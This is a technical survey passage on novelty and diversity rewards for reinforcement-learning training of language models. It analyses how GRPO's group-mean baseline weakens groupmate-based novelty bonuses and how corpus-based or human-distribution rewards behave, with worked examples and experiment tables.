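*SetPO* adds its credit to the advantage, so a wrong answer also gets some credit for being unusual, and the weight λ has to be small enough that correctness still outweighs novelty. But the credits are themselves small, so λ may need to look large for them to have any effect.

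In a toy problem with twelve possible answers, four of them rewarded, ordinary GRPO concentrated on one answer while *SetPO* continued to cover the correct ones. On six sets of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 47.2 percent on a single attempt after GRPO and 52.8 percent when *SetPO* was added. The gain over DAPO, a stronger variant of GRPO, was 2.1 points.

*Rewarding the Rare* (2026) uses a language model as a judge to sort the solutions to a problem by strategy, not wording. A correct solution then gets more weight if few others in its group share its strategy. The weight applies to advantages that GRPO has already computed, so a group in which every solution is correct still contributes nothing, even if some of the solutions are unusual. Darling adjusts the rewards before GRPO subtracts the mean, so it can still distinguish a rare correct solution from a common one in such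 a group.

**Balanced categories.** For features with a short fixed list of values, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos reward an even split instead of rarity. Their reward for tone classes each story as humorous, somber or neutral, so the most even split of eight stories is three, three and two. If six stories are humorous, one somber and one neutral, each humorous story scores 0.4 and each of the others 0.8. Under a simple rarity score, the single somber story would get full marks, even though a second somber story would make the group more balanced.

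Novelty can also be measured with the policy's own likelihood. In a very large group, the share of groupmates that give the same answer y approaches π(y), the probability that the policy gives it. The training program can usually read π(y) from the model, so it could use 1 − π(y), or any score that falls as π(y) rises, without comparing responses. GRPO-Unlikeliness uses a score of this kind. On both Llama models, it produced more distinct answers than GRPO and fewer than Darling, but its AlpacaEval win rate was the lowest of the three.

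The shortcut is exact for one-word answers but unreliable for longer text, because the model gives a probability for a particular wording and the developer cares about the idea. Suppose a policy tells the bug joke 70 percent of the time, spread evenly over 1,000 wordings, and tells another joke 2 percent of the time, always in the same words. Each wording of the bug joke has a probability of 0.0007, so a likelihood score rates the more common joke as rarer. Longer responses also tend to look rarer, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1. Li and colleagues similarly object that rewards adding up the model's uncertainty token by token favour verbose answers.

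### Group size and cost

The expected mean-form score is 1 − π(y) at any group size, but the expected nearest-form score falls as the group grows, because an answer y scores 1 only if none of the other K − 1 samples in its group matches it. This happens with probability (1 − π(y))^(K−1).

| Answer | Probability | Mean form, any group size | Nearest form, 8 in a group | Nearest form, 64 in a group |
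|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| banana | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| mango | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| quince | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

Enlarging the group mainly makes the score more precise under the mean form, but under the nearest form it also makes the reward stricter. In a group of eight, a mango has no match more than half the time and then gets the same full score as an unmatched quince, so it takes many training steps to distinguish them. Larger groups also contain rare answers more often, with a quince appearing in 15 percent of groups of eight and 73 percent of groups of 64.

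In practice, bigger groups haven't reliably brought more variety. Albalak and colleagues trained the embedding version with 8, 16, 32 and 64 responses per prompt. Between 8 and 64 responses, the number of distinct answers fell from 33.4 to 24.5 and quality fell from 77.3 to 69.1. The reward also included distance from the untrained model's answers. That distance did increase with group size, so the decline may reflect a conflict between the two reward terms.

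A group of K responses has K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 for a group of eight and 2,016 for a group of 64. If a classifier has to read each pair, Darling's batch of 32 prompts takes up to 896 comparisons per training step on the 8B model. Embeddings take less computation, since the program embeds each response once and then compares them with simple arithmetic. In *DRA-GRPO* that arithmetic grows with the square of the group size. Leave-one-out credit reuses the same table of similarities without further model calls. Gao and colleagues point out that if a judge has to rate the set as a whole, the program needs an extra call for each response it leaves out. For large groups, generating the responses usually takes the most computation, since 64 responses take eight times as much generation as eight.

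## How the group average distorts a reward based on groupmates

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward. If a response's reward depends only on the response itself, this makes training less noisy without changing its average direction. A novelty score measured against groupmates does not meet this condition, because each response affects the other scores that go into the mean. Gao and colleagues proved that the subtraction then removes more than half of a pairwise novelty bonus at every group size, and all of it when a group has two responses.

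### A response's effect on its groupmates

Suppose three answers in a group of four are apple, apple and banana, and the fourth is either another apple or a quince. Each answer's novelty score is the share of its groupmates that differ from it.

| Fourth answer | Its own score | Scores of apple, apple, banana | Groupmates' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1 | 5/3 |
| quince | 1 | 2/3, 2/3, 1 | 7/3 |

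Changing the fourth answer from apple to quince raises its own score by 2/3. The change also raises its groupmates' total score by 2/3, because the other two apples now each have one duplicate instead of two. If the goal is a varied group, the reward for quince should include both gains, or 4/3 in total.

The general version needs two quantities for any response y. Its own value is the average reward that y gets, taken over the groupmates the policy might sample. Its effect on groupmates is the average total reward that the other K − 1 responses get when y is in the group. On average, a training step raises or lowers the probability of y according to

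own value + α × effect on groupmates

compared with the average of this sum over the policy's responses. Only α depends on the training method, apart from a scale factor that acts like a change in step size:

- α = +1 for the true gradient, the direction that raises the group's average reward fastest
- α = 0 for training without a baseline from the group
- α = −1/(K − 1) for GRPO, which is −1 at K = 2, −1/3 at K = 4 and −1/7 at K = 8

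In the example, GRPO's credit for quince over apple is 2/3 − (1/3 × 2/3) = 4/9, a third of the 4/3 that quince should get.

The proof depends on when a baseline averages out. A training step changes the log-probability of y in proportion to its advantage. Adding the same number to the advantage of every possible y has no effect on average, because the probabilities have to sum to 1 and can't all rise together, so subtracting a baseline is normally harmless. Here, however, the groupmates' mean reward depends on y. For a given y, it averages 1/(K − 1) times the effect of y on its groupmates, so subtracting it puts that effect into the advantage with a minus sign. GRPO's mean also includes the reward of y itself, but this only multiplies the whole advantage by (K − 1)/K. In the true gradient, the effect of y on its groupmates has a plus sign, because the objective is the reward of the whole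 group, including theirs.

GRPO therefore favours responses that score above their groupmates, and lowering the groupmates' scores works as well as raising a response's own score. Gao and colleagues compare this to a zero-sum tournament.

Instead of α = +1, a developer might reasonably want α = 0, which credits each response only for its own reward, with the groupmates held fixed. GRPO does neither, since its α is negative at every group size. The published papers mostly report properties of a whole set of answers, such as pass@k or the number of distinct answers, and α = +1 fits those measures best.

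### Two samples per prompt

Small groups save computation, and the smallest group GRPO can use has two responses. Suppose every fruit has a quality of 1 and the reward adds 1 when the two answers differ.

| Group | Rewards | Group mean | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple, banana | 2, 2 | 2 | 0, 0 |
| apple, apple | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |

The distance between two answers is the same in both directions, so in a group of two both get the same bonus, and subtracting the mean cancels it. Two different, equally good answers therefore have no effect on training, just like two copies of one good answer. If banana's quality were 0.5, the advantages in the first group would be +0.25 for apple and −0.25 for banana, the same as without a bonus. Raising the bonus weight doesn't help, because the larger bonus cancels too. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help either, since with two responses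 it keeps only the sign of the difference in rewards.

A reward that multiplies quality by novelty, as Darling's does, can make this distortion worse. Let the reward be q × (1 + λd), where q is quality, d is the distance between the two answers and λ is the weight on novelty. The two advantages are plus and minus half the quality difference, times (1 + λd). With qualities of 1 and 0.5 and λ = 1, the advantages are about ±0.25 when the answers are nearly identical and ±0.5 when they are as far apart as possible (d = 1). The novelty term strengthens the push toward the better answer most when the two answers differ most, which is the opposite of its purpose.

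### Where training ends for the four fruits

Larger groups preserve part of the bonus. In a pairwise bonus, each distance counts equally toward both responses, so the effect on groupmates is as large as the response's own bonus. The true gradient gives the bonus a weight of 1 + 1 = 2, while GRPO gives it 1 − 1/(K − 1). The surviving share is

(K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

When a bonus compares responses in pairs, GRPO gives it only a fraction of its intended weight relative to rewards that depend on a single response. With K responses per group, that fraction is 0 at K = 2, 1/3 at K = 4 and 3/7 at K = 8. It approaches 1/2 in very large groups, where GRPO behaves like training without a group baseline. A bonus that depends on three responses at a time keeps less than a third of its intended weight.

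The missing weight changes the policy that training settles on. Give apple, banana, mango and quince qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and add the share of groupmates that differ with a bonus weight λ of 1. The end point has a formula like the one in the previous section, with 1 + α in place of the 2:

π(y) = (quality of y − ν) / ((1 + α)λ), or 0 if this is negative

Here ν is again the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At K = 2, GRPO has 1 + α = 0, so the formula doesn't apply and only quality matters.

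| Training method | apple | banana | mango | quince | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, K = 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO, K = 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| GRPO, K = 8 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| No group baseline, any K | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| True gradient, any K | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.61 |

In the K = 4 row, each answer's value under GRPO is its quality plus 2/3 of its chance of differing from a groupmate. Apple's value is 1 + (2/3 × 0.125) = 1.08 and banana's is 0.5 + (2/3 × 0.875) = 1.08, so on average training doesn't move probability between them. Mango's value would be only 0.2 + 2/3 = 0.87 even if no groupmate ever matched it, so its probability falls toward zero.

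The policy in the running example started with a 46 percent chance that two answers differ. From that starting point, GRPO with this bonus would reduce variety at all three group sizes, even though the bonus rewards variety.

Gao and colleagues compared these end points with the probabilities a 9-billion-parameter model learned in the four-option test described in the previous section. After GRPO training with two samples per prompt, the model put all the probability on the best option whether the bonus weight was 0, 1 or 5. It gave that option a probability of 0.878 at K = 4 and 0.797 at K = 8. The probabilities were nearly the same on 64 prompts that the model hadn't trained on.

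Implementations of GRPO often add features that the formula leaves out. Dividing by the standard deviation lowered apple's share from 0.875 to about 0.69 at K = 4 and from 0.79 to about 0.71 at K = 8, but mango and quince still ended with nothing. This small gain in variety may not carry over to open-ended text, where the same division reduced the number of distinct answers in Darling by more than a third. GRPO also usually limits how far one step can change a probability, and it may reuse each batch several times. In simulations, these two features moved the end points by at most 0.074 in total across the four options, while the end points of GRPO and the true gradient were 0.50 to 1.10 apart.

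### Survey answers and open-ended prompts

The four-option test has known end points, so it is weak evidence about ordinary prompts. Two larger experiments used the same model with Team-GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO that follows the true gradient.

GlobalOpinionQA is a collection of survey questions with answers from people in many countries. The model had to answer with one letter, as a randomly selected adult of a given country would. The reward was twice the human share of the chosen answer minus the share of groupmates that gave the same answer, so it combines a target with a groupmate novelty score. The best possible policy under this reward reproduces the human shares exactly. Training used 32,372 question-country pairs, and the test used 510 new questions. The error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the human shares, was 0.197 before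 training.

| Method | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| No group baseline | 0.131 | same expected update | same expected update |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

As the theory had predicted before the run, GRPO with two samples collapsed onto the most common human answer on 97 percent of test items, where at least 90 percent of its samples agreed. Its error rose to two and a half times that of the untrained model. Larger groups prevented this full collapse but left GRPO only slightly better than no training. Every method used 256 samples per step, so the larger groups covered fewer questions.

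The second experiment is closer to how developers use novelty rewards. The model trained for 150 steps on real chat prompts with the reward q × (1 + 2D), where D is the average embedding distance to the groupmates. For the test, it answered each of 400 NoveltyBench prompts ten times. Utility is the sum of the quality of the answers that differ from earlier ones, with less weight on later answers.

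| Model | Distinct answers in 10 | Utility | Quality of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, K = 2 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 2 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, K = 8 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 8 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

When asked for a random prime between 1 and 50, the model trained with GRPO at K = 2 answered 23 in seven of ten samples, while the Team-GRPO model gave six different primes. When the experimenters raised the novelty weight from 0.25 to 1 and then to 2, the average distance between GRPO's training samples fell from 0.193 to 0.186 and then to 0.147, as the two-sample formula predicts.

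GRPO also moved further from the starting model than Team-GRPO did, which by itself could reduce variety, so the comparison includes GRPO checkpoints at the same KL distance from the starting model as Team-GRPO. Team-GRPO still gave 1.12 more distinct answers at K = 2 and 0.72 more at K = 8. When a different language model judged the answers to 100 of the prompts, Team-GRPO again had more distinct answers at both group sizes.

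Compared with the untrained model, Team-GRPO added only about 0.2 distinct answers, so the correction mainly kept variety that GRPO would have destroyed. It also lowered the quality of the first answer, by about half a point at K = 2, so a developer whose users ask each question once may prefer the GRPO model. These results all come from one 9-billion-parameter model trained without a KL penalty, and nobody has yet shown how large the difference is in a full-scale pipeline.

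### Crediting each response for its effect on the group

Team-GRPO replaces the usual advantage with a corrected credit. Let R be the total reward of a set of responses, computed as if that set were the whole group. Then

credit of y = R(group) − K/(K − 1) × R(group without y)

The first term contains the rewards of y and its groupmates, so it gives y's effect on its groupmates a weight of +1. The second term doesn't depend on y, so it averages out and only reduces noise.

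In the group apple, apple, banana, mango, with a quality of 1 for each answer and a bonus weight of 1, the rewards are 1.67, 1.67, 2 and 2, which total 7.33. Without one of the apples, the other three answers all differ and earn 2 each, so that apple's credit is 7.33 − (4/3 × 6) = −0.67. Without the banana, the rewards are 1.5, 1.5 and 2, so its credit is 7.33 − (4/3 × 5) = +0.67. GRPO would give −0.17 and +0.17, so the corrected credits are four times as large. A factor of 4/3 would apply to quality as well and only changes the step size, while the remaining factor of 3 restores the bonus to its full weight.

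When a group has only two responses (K = 2), removing one leaves the other with no groupmate, so its novelty score is undefined. The program instead credits each response with the sum of both rewards, minus an estimate of that sum that doesn't use the response itself. If about half the pairs in the batch differ, the estimate for two fruits of quality 1 is about 3. An apple and a banana have a sum of 4, so each gets +1, while two apples have a sum of 2, so each gets −1. Training can now distinguish these two groups, which are the ones in the table for two samples.

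The calculation reuses the distances already computed for the novelty score. It is noisier than subtracting the mean of the groupmates' rewards. In exact calculations, its variance is 1.1 to 2.1 times as high for groups of four or more and 5.3 times as high at K = 3. Using more prompts per step reduces this noise but not GRPO's bias.

Li and colleagues' leave-one-out credit is an earlier case of the same correction, for one measure of variety. They add it after GRPO has subtracted the group's mean, so the subtraction can't cancel it. Their credit looks small partly because it lacks the factor of K in Team-GRPO.

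### When a larger bonus weight is enough

When the bonus is added to quality, a developer can keep ordinary GRPO and multiply the bonus weight by 2(K − 1)/(K − 2). The multiplier is 3 at K = 4 and 7/3 at K = 8. In the four-option test, tripling the weight at K = 4 gave trained probabilities of 0.54, 0.29, 0.13 and 0.05, almost exactly the probabilities that training on the true gradient reaches. No weight works at K = 2, where the formula divides by zero.

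Rescaling is also inexact when the reward multiplies quality by novelty. Suppose two different answers have qualities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their pair contributes 0.9 to one reward and 0.5 to the other. This is the same as giving each answer 0.7, then transferring 0.2 from the worse answer to the better one. The transfer leaves the group's total unchanged, so the true gradient gives it no weight and gives the equal part a weight of 2. At K = 8, GRPO gives the equal part a weight of 6/7 and the transfer a weight of 8/7. A larger novelty weight multiplies both by the same factor, so it can't remove the transfer.

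How much this matters depends on the distance measure. For examples with a few possible answers, Gao and colleagues calculated the share of the best possible group reward that GRPO reaches. The second figure in each cell uses the best novelty weight they found.

| Reward | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality × novelty, same-or-different distance | 0%, then 0% | 88%, then 100% | 93%, then 99.8% |
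| Quality × novelty, embedding distance | 0.3%, then 11% | 61%, then 89% | 70%, then 96% |

The table suggests that the group mean causes only a small loss for Darling, which uses a same-or-different classifier and groups of eight. This may explain why Darling's original experiments kept or raised the number of distinct answers, while the embedding version in the NoveltyBench experiment lost variety at the same group size.

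Other formulas from the previous section give different results. If copies of an answer split one unit of reward, GRPO reaches 61 percent of the best group reward at K = 2 and all of it at K = 4 and 8. If only answers with no match in the group earn a reward, which is the nearest form with a same-or-different distance, GRPO reaches 3 percent at K = 2, 94 percent at K = 4 and 40 percent at K = 8. Training without a group baseline does no better at K = 4 or 8, so the shortfall there comes from ignoring how an answer affects its groupmates' rewards, and a bigger group doesn't fix it.

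If the whole group shares a single score, every response gets the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the reward gives no training signal. To avoid this, *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) splits 256 responses to a prompt into four subgroups and compares the subgroups' scores. On most of its training tasks, however, the median error ended at the untrained model's level.

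### The argument that the usual estimator is unbiased

The opposite view comes from Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*. Their method, GAPO, feeds a reward based on the whole group into standard GRPO. For a prompt with L valid answers, a valid response gets

1 − (its answer's share of the valid responses in the group − 1/L)

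and an invalid response gets −1. They argue that the update is unbiased if the reward is finite, doesn't contain the model's parameters explicitly, and has no randomness that depends on them. The reward uses only the sampled answers, so it meets all three conditions.

Two samples are enough to test the argument. With four valid fruits, apple and banana each make up half the group and get 1 − (1/2 − 1/4) = 0.75, while two apples get 1 − (1 − 1/4) = 0.25 each. Both samples get the same reward in either case, so GRPO's advantages are zero and the policy never changes. But the average reward, which is 0.25 plus half the chance that two answers differ, does depend on the policy. It is 0.48 for the starting policy in the running example and 0.625 for a policy that gives all four fruits equally often. Since the starting policy could raise its average reward, the gradient isn't zero, and an update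 that is always zero can't be an unbiased estimate of it.

The three conditions guarantee an unbiased update if each response gets credit for the whole group's reward. GRPO instead credits each response with its own reward minus the group mean. With an ordinary reward, the difference averages out because one response can't change another's score. With GAPO's reward, one response can change another's score, so the difference doesn't average out. On a narrower reading, in which each response should maximise its own reward against fixed groupmates, the argument would hold for training without a group baseline, but it fails once the group mean is subtracted.

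GAPO nevertheless made the models' answers more varied in its experiments. Before training, the Qwen2.5 models favoured a few items when asked to pick one from a list of eight. After training, they picked each item about equally often in categories that weren't in the training data. Across ten open-ended categories such as cities and celebrities, the 32-billion-parameter model named an average of 147 different items in 500 attempts, up from 24.

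These results fit the theory of Gao and colleagues. GAPO trains with groups of 32, which leaves 15/31 of the bonus, and gives all valid answers the same quality score. When quality scores are equal, even a weakened bonus leads to an even split, as it did for the four equally good fruits. Anschel and colleagues list the assumption of equally valid answers as a limitation. A developer who added a graded quality score to GAPO's reward would face the distortion that these experiments avoided.

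Arabi and colleagues point out a smaller flaw in GAPO's frequency count. The count includes the response being scored, so it overstates how common the answer is. When all K responses in a group are valid, this multiplies the penalty for repetition by (K − 1)/K, which reduces it by about 3 percent when K is 32.

Two other papers found the same kind of bias in narrower settings. Arabi and colleagues use a reward of twice the gap between an answer's target probability and its share among the groupmates. They prove that the expected update is exact before GRPO subtracts the group mean, and that the subtraction adds a push of size 1/K toward fewer answers. Doubling the share makes up for most of the lost weight. The remaining error shifts the end point by at most 1/(K − 2) in total variation, a measure of the difference between two distributions that runs from 0 to 1. For a group of 64, the shift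 is at most 0.016. On the survey questions, a version of this reward had an error of 0.096 at K = 4, against 0.074 for Team-GRPO, and matched Team-GRPO at K = 8.

In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) study training for the best of K attempts. They score a response by the expected amount by which its reward beats the best of K − 1 others. Each groupmate's score therefore depends on the response, so the mean of the groupmates' scores is a biased baseline even though it excludes the response's own score. They correct this by recomputing each groupmate's score with the response removed before taking the mean. Team-GRPO uses the same idea for any reward that depends on the group.

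### References that leave the groupmates out

The distortion occurs only when a response can change its groupmates' rewards. If the reference set is a text corpus, a frozen model or an archive from earlier steps, an apple gets the same reward whatever else is in the group. The effect on groupmates is then the same whichever response is sampled and averages out, so α no longer matters and GRPO's mean only reduces noise.

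With two samples per group and the reference set of ten fruit names from the first section, the mean-form novelty score is 0.4 for apple and 0.7 for banana. If both answers have a quality of 1, a group of one apple and one banana has rewards of 1.4 and 1.7 and advantages of −0.15 and +0.15, which keep the full 0.3 difference in novelty. A group of two apples still has zero advantages, but the mixed groups push the policy toward the answer with the higher reward, so the average update is correct.

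An archive avoids this distortion only if the program scores the group before adding it to the archive. Otherwise, each response is part of its groupmates' reference set and the distortion returns, although it is small when the archive is large.

A reference pooled over the batch also contains some groupmates. In the earlier batch of 12 stories, three of the 11 stories in each comparison answer the same prompt, so the group mean distorts only the part of the score that comes from those three. Albalak and colleagues compare each primer only with primers for other prompts, so GRPO's mean leaves that term intact. The update still gives a primer no credit for making the primers for other prompts more distinctive, because those rewards belong to other groups, so α = 0 for that part of the training.

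Computing the novelty score from the model's own probabilities, as 1 − π(y), also avoids using groupmates. But this reward contains the model's parameters, unlike GAPO's. The standard update ignores how the reward changes with the parameters, so it gives the bonus half its true weight. That is more than GRPO preserves with a pairwise bonus at any group size, and a developer can correct the shortfall by doubling the bonus weight, even at K = 2.

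## Measuring novelty against human writing

Human writing is a fixed reference, so measuring novelty against it avoids the distortion that GRPO's group mean causes when answers are scored against their groupmates. But a fixed reference doesn't reward the policy for varying its answers. The answer furthest from human writing keeps the highest score however often the policy repeats it.

### Scoring a response against a corpus

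For short answers, developers can score novelty by counting how many people gave each answer. If 40 percent of people name apple when asked for a fruit, apple's novelty score is 0.60, the chance that a randomly chosen person gave a different answer. This is the mean form, and it needs human answers to the same prompt, which few sources other than surveys supply. For stories and essays, developers can instead check how much of the response already appears in a large collection of text.

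*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Creativity Index, which measures a response's novelty against RedPajama, an English collection of 900 million web documents. A program finds runs of at least L consecutive words that appear in both the response and the corpus. A word counts as original if it belongs to no such run, and L-uniqueness is the share of words in the response that are original.

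Suppose a response has 20 words. Words 1 to 8 form a run that occurs somewhere on the web, and so do words 12 to 17. With a minimum run length of L = 5, the two runs cover 14 words, so L-uniqueness is 6/20, or 0.30. With L = 7, only the eight-word run counts, and L-uniqueness rises to 0.60. It is 1 when L is 9 or more. The Creativity Index adds up these values over a range of minimum lengths. For lengths 5 to 11, this response would get 4.8 out of 7.

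The score is a nearest form applied to fragments, because a single matching document makes a run unoriginal. Checking every run of five or more words would take 136 lookups for the 20 words. The search program needs at most 40, because if the run from word 3 to word 10 occurs in the corpus, so does the run from word 4 to word 10, and the program never has to go back to an earlier end point. Each exact lookup takes milliseconds. When one fails, the program can test for a paraphrase with Word Mover's Distance, which measures how far apart the words of two snippets lie in an embedding space. To save time, it tests only the documents that a keyword search ranks as most similar to the response.

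Lu and colleagues compared professional writers with GPT-3, ChatGPT and several open models. On exact matches, the human texts scored 52 percent higher than the models' texts for novels, 31 percent higher for poems and 115 percent higher for speeches. Training on human preferences lowered the models' scores by an average of 30 percent. Instructions such as "be bold and creative" did not significantly change ChatGPT's score, so prompting alone is unlikely to close the gap.

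Counting paraphrases as matches widened the human lead for novels from 52 to 103 percent. So some long passages in the models' text had new wording but were close in meaning to existing text. A reward that counted only exact matches would give full credit for such rewording, the same weakness that counting four-word sequences showed in the Darling experiments.

### What an unchanging score does to the policy

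Let N(y) be the novelty score of answer y against the corpus. The policy's average score is

average score = Σ π(y) × N(y)

This average resembles the one for groupmates, Σ π(y) × (1 − π(y)), but N(y) doesn't depend on the policy, so the average is linear in the probabilities. A weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the policy that maximises this one gives the highest-scoring answer every time. With groupmates as the reference, an answer's score falls as the policy gives it more often, but here the score stays the same.

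Suppose that when people are asked to name a fruit, 40 percent say apple, 30 percent banana, 25 percent mango and 5 percent quince. If an answer's novelty is one minus its share, the scores are 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.95. A policy that always answers "quince" averages 0.95, while one that splits its answers evenly among the four fruits averages 0.75, so the novelty reward is highest for a policy with no variety.

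A KL penalty can hold the policy back. Let λ be the weight on novelty, β the strength of the penalty and π₀ the starting policy. If all the answers have the same quality, training maximises

λ × Σ π(y) N(y) − β × Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

By the same balance argument as for groupmates, λN(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) has the same value for every answer at the best policy, and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(λN(y) / β) / Z

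where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula has the same form as the one that Wang and colleagues found for training with a KL penalty, with novelty in the place of correctness. Only the ratio λ/β matters. The table starts from the policy in the running example.

| λ/β | apple | banana | mango | quince | Average novelty score | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
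| 0 (starting policy) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| 40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The same reward first makes the policy's answers more varied, then less varied. Variety peaks at a ratio of about 10, where the four fruits are almost equally likely, and at 20 it is already lower than before training. The average novelty score rises in every row, so a developer who tracked only that score would see steady progress even as the policy converged on quince. The developer also needs to track the chance that two answers to the same prompt differ.

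The right ratio is hard to find because the odds of quince against apple grow exponentially with it, by a factor of exp(0.35 × λ/β). That factor is 33 at a ratio of 10 and about 1,100 at a ratio of 20. The right ratio also depends on the starting policy, which differs from prompt to prompt. If quince had started at one in 10,000 instead of one in 50, a ratio of 10 would raise it only to about one in 500. Using one ratio for a whole training run can therefore make the policy collapse on some prompts and leave the rare answers to others almost as rare as before.

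Without the KL penalty, a similar sequence occurs over time. For the softmax policy, the expected updates again depend on how far each answer's novelty score is from the average. They start at −0.027 for apple, +0.012 for banana, +0.009 for mango and +0.006 for quince, so the policy becomes more varied. Banana starts to lose probability once the average score passes 0.70, and mango does once it passes 0.75, after which only quince gains. A developer who stops early may get a varied policy, but further training collapses it onto quince.

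A yes-or-no check against the corpus instead scores all four fruits 0, because they all appear somewhere on the web, and scores any answer that the web lacks 1. The exponential factor is then the same for every unseen answer. Training moves probability from answers in the corpus to unseen ones, but the unseen answers keep the proportions they had in the starting policy, so one that was ten times as likely as the rest stays ten times as likely.

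Quality also needs more protection than the table suggests, because an answer that isn't a fruit is missing from the human answers and gets a novelty score of 1. If the reward is quality plus λ times novelty, with a quality of 1 for a fruit and 0 for anything else, "carburettor" gets a higher total than "apple" when λ exceeds 2.5 and a higher total than "quince" when λ exceeds 20. A quality gate avoids this by rewarding novelty only in answers that are fruits.

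A fixed corpus doesn't encourage variety across prompts either, because each text is checked on its own. If no published story has a hero called Oswin, all twelve stories in the earlier batch could use that name and get full marks for it.

*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, by Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), also found that existing models can give an unusual response without giving varied ones. None of the tests in the paper significantly predicted how varied a model's answers to open-ended prompts were. One of them, the Divergent Association Task, asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible and scores the average embedding distance between them. The top-scoring model, GPT-5.4, used "quasar" in 39 of its 40 responses. The task compares the nouns within one response, not with a corpus, and the paper uses it to evaluate models,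 not to train them. But its scoring rule is also fixed, so a model can repeat a good response without losing points.

### Moving toward the human distribution

A developer can also use human answers as a target, so that the reward for an answer depends on whether the policy gives it more or less often than people do. For example, the reward from Arabi and colleagues in the previous section is twice the gap between an answer's target share and its share among the groupmates. The next table compares this reward with distance from human answers, first for the starting policy and then for the policy that had collapsed onto quince at a ratio of 20.

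| Answer | Human share | Distance from human answers | Average reward toward human shares, starting policy | Average reward toward human shares, collapsed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.60 | +0.75 |
| banana | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.20 | +0.49 |
| mango | 0.25 | 0.75 | +0.34 | +0.38 |
| quince | 0.05 | 0.95 | +0.06 | −1.61 |

Under the starting policy, the reward for moving toward the human shares is largest for mango, which people name three times as often as the policy does. Quince gets almost no reward because it is rare in both the human answers and the policy's. After the collapse, rewarding distance from human answers still favours quince as much as before, while the reward for moving toward them strongly penalises it. That reward is zero for every answer once the policy matches the human shares. Two answers from the policy then differ 69 percent of the time, compared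 with 46 percent for the starting policy and 75 percent for an even split.

The two rewards are closely related. With same-or-different distances, the reward toward human shares equals

2 × (average distance from groupmates − average distance from human answers)

Training toward human writing uses the groupmate novelty score minus the corpus novelty score as the reward. The policy then learns to cover what people say in the proportions in which they say it. An answer that no person gives has a target share of zero, so it can never earn a positive reward. Training away from human writing adds the corpus score instead. This rewards the policy for answers that people rarely or never give, and the groupmate term keeps it from repeating one of them.

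Most of the experiments by Arabi and colleagues use targets that the prompt states outright, such as a coin that lands on heads 0.5 percent of the time. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on 80 such targets. Before training, the model could describe the coin correctly but gave heads a probability of 68 percent. After training, it gave heads a probability of 4 percent. They measured error as the total variation distance between the model's samples and the target, minus the distance a perfect sampler would have after the same number of draws. Outside one family of targets with many rare outcomes, training cut the median error from 0.477 to 0.101. On 100 targets from families not used in training, the error fell from 0.589 to 0.376. The survey experiments in the previous section apply the same idea to real human answers.

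Arabi and colleagues also tested a reward for variety with no target, combining a reward for valid answers with an entropy bonus, which encourages the model to spread its probabilities more evenly. This run sampled worse than the untrained model, with a median error of 0.663 against 0.477 on the training targets and 0.730 against 0.483 on new parameter settings of the same families. The result isn't surprising for a coin that should almost always land on tails, since the bonus pushes toward an even split. The experiment doesn't test distance from a corpus, but it suggests that a developer who wants human proportions can't get them from a general push toward variety.

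The size of the reward matters for rare answers. Arabi and colleagues tried a simpler version that gives only +1 or −1, depending on whether an answer is less or more common among the groupmates than it should be. In a group of 64, an answer with a target of one in 1,000 counts as too common if even one groupmate gives it and too rare if none does. The reward then doesn't depend on the target, and by their calculation it stays positive on average until the model gives the answer about 11 times in 1,000. On the family with many rare outcomes, the simpler version ended with a median distance of 0.60 from the target, compared with 0.10 for the full reward. Human answers to open questions often include many rare responses, so the same problem is likely there.

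Human answers are available as training examples, so imitation is the obvious alternative to a reward. In the same paper, supervised training on the target probabilities fitted the training targets more closely than reinforcement learning did, with a median error of 0.053. But it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 10 percentage points and its score on an instruction-following test by 23. Reinforcement learning changed neither score by more than 1.6 points. The setup slightly favoured reinforcement learning, which had a KL penalty and a learning rate one fifth as high.

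The method described so far needs a finite list of answers that the program can count. Arabi and colleagues propose extending it to free text by using example responses as the target and measuring similarity instead of looking for exact matches. The formula above already fits this extension because it contains only average distances. The extension would require several human responses to each prompt, and their paper doesn't test it.

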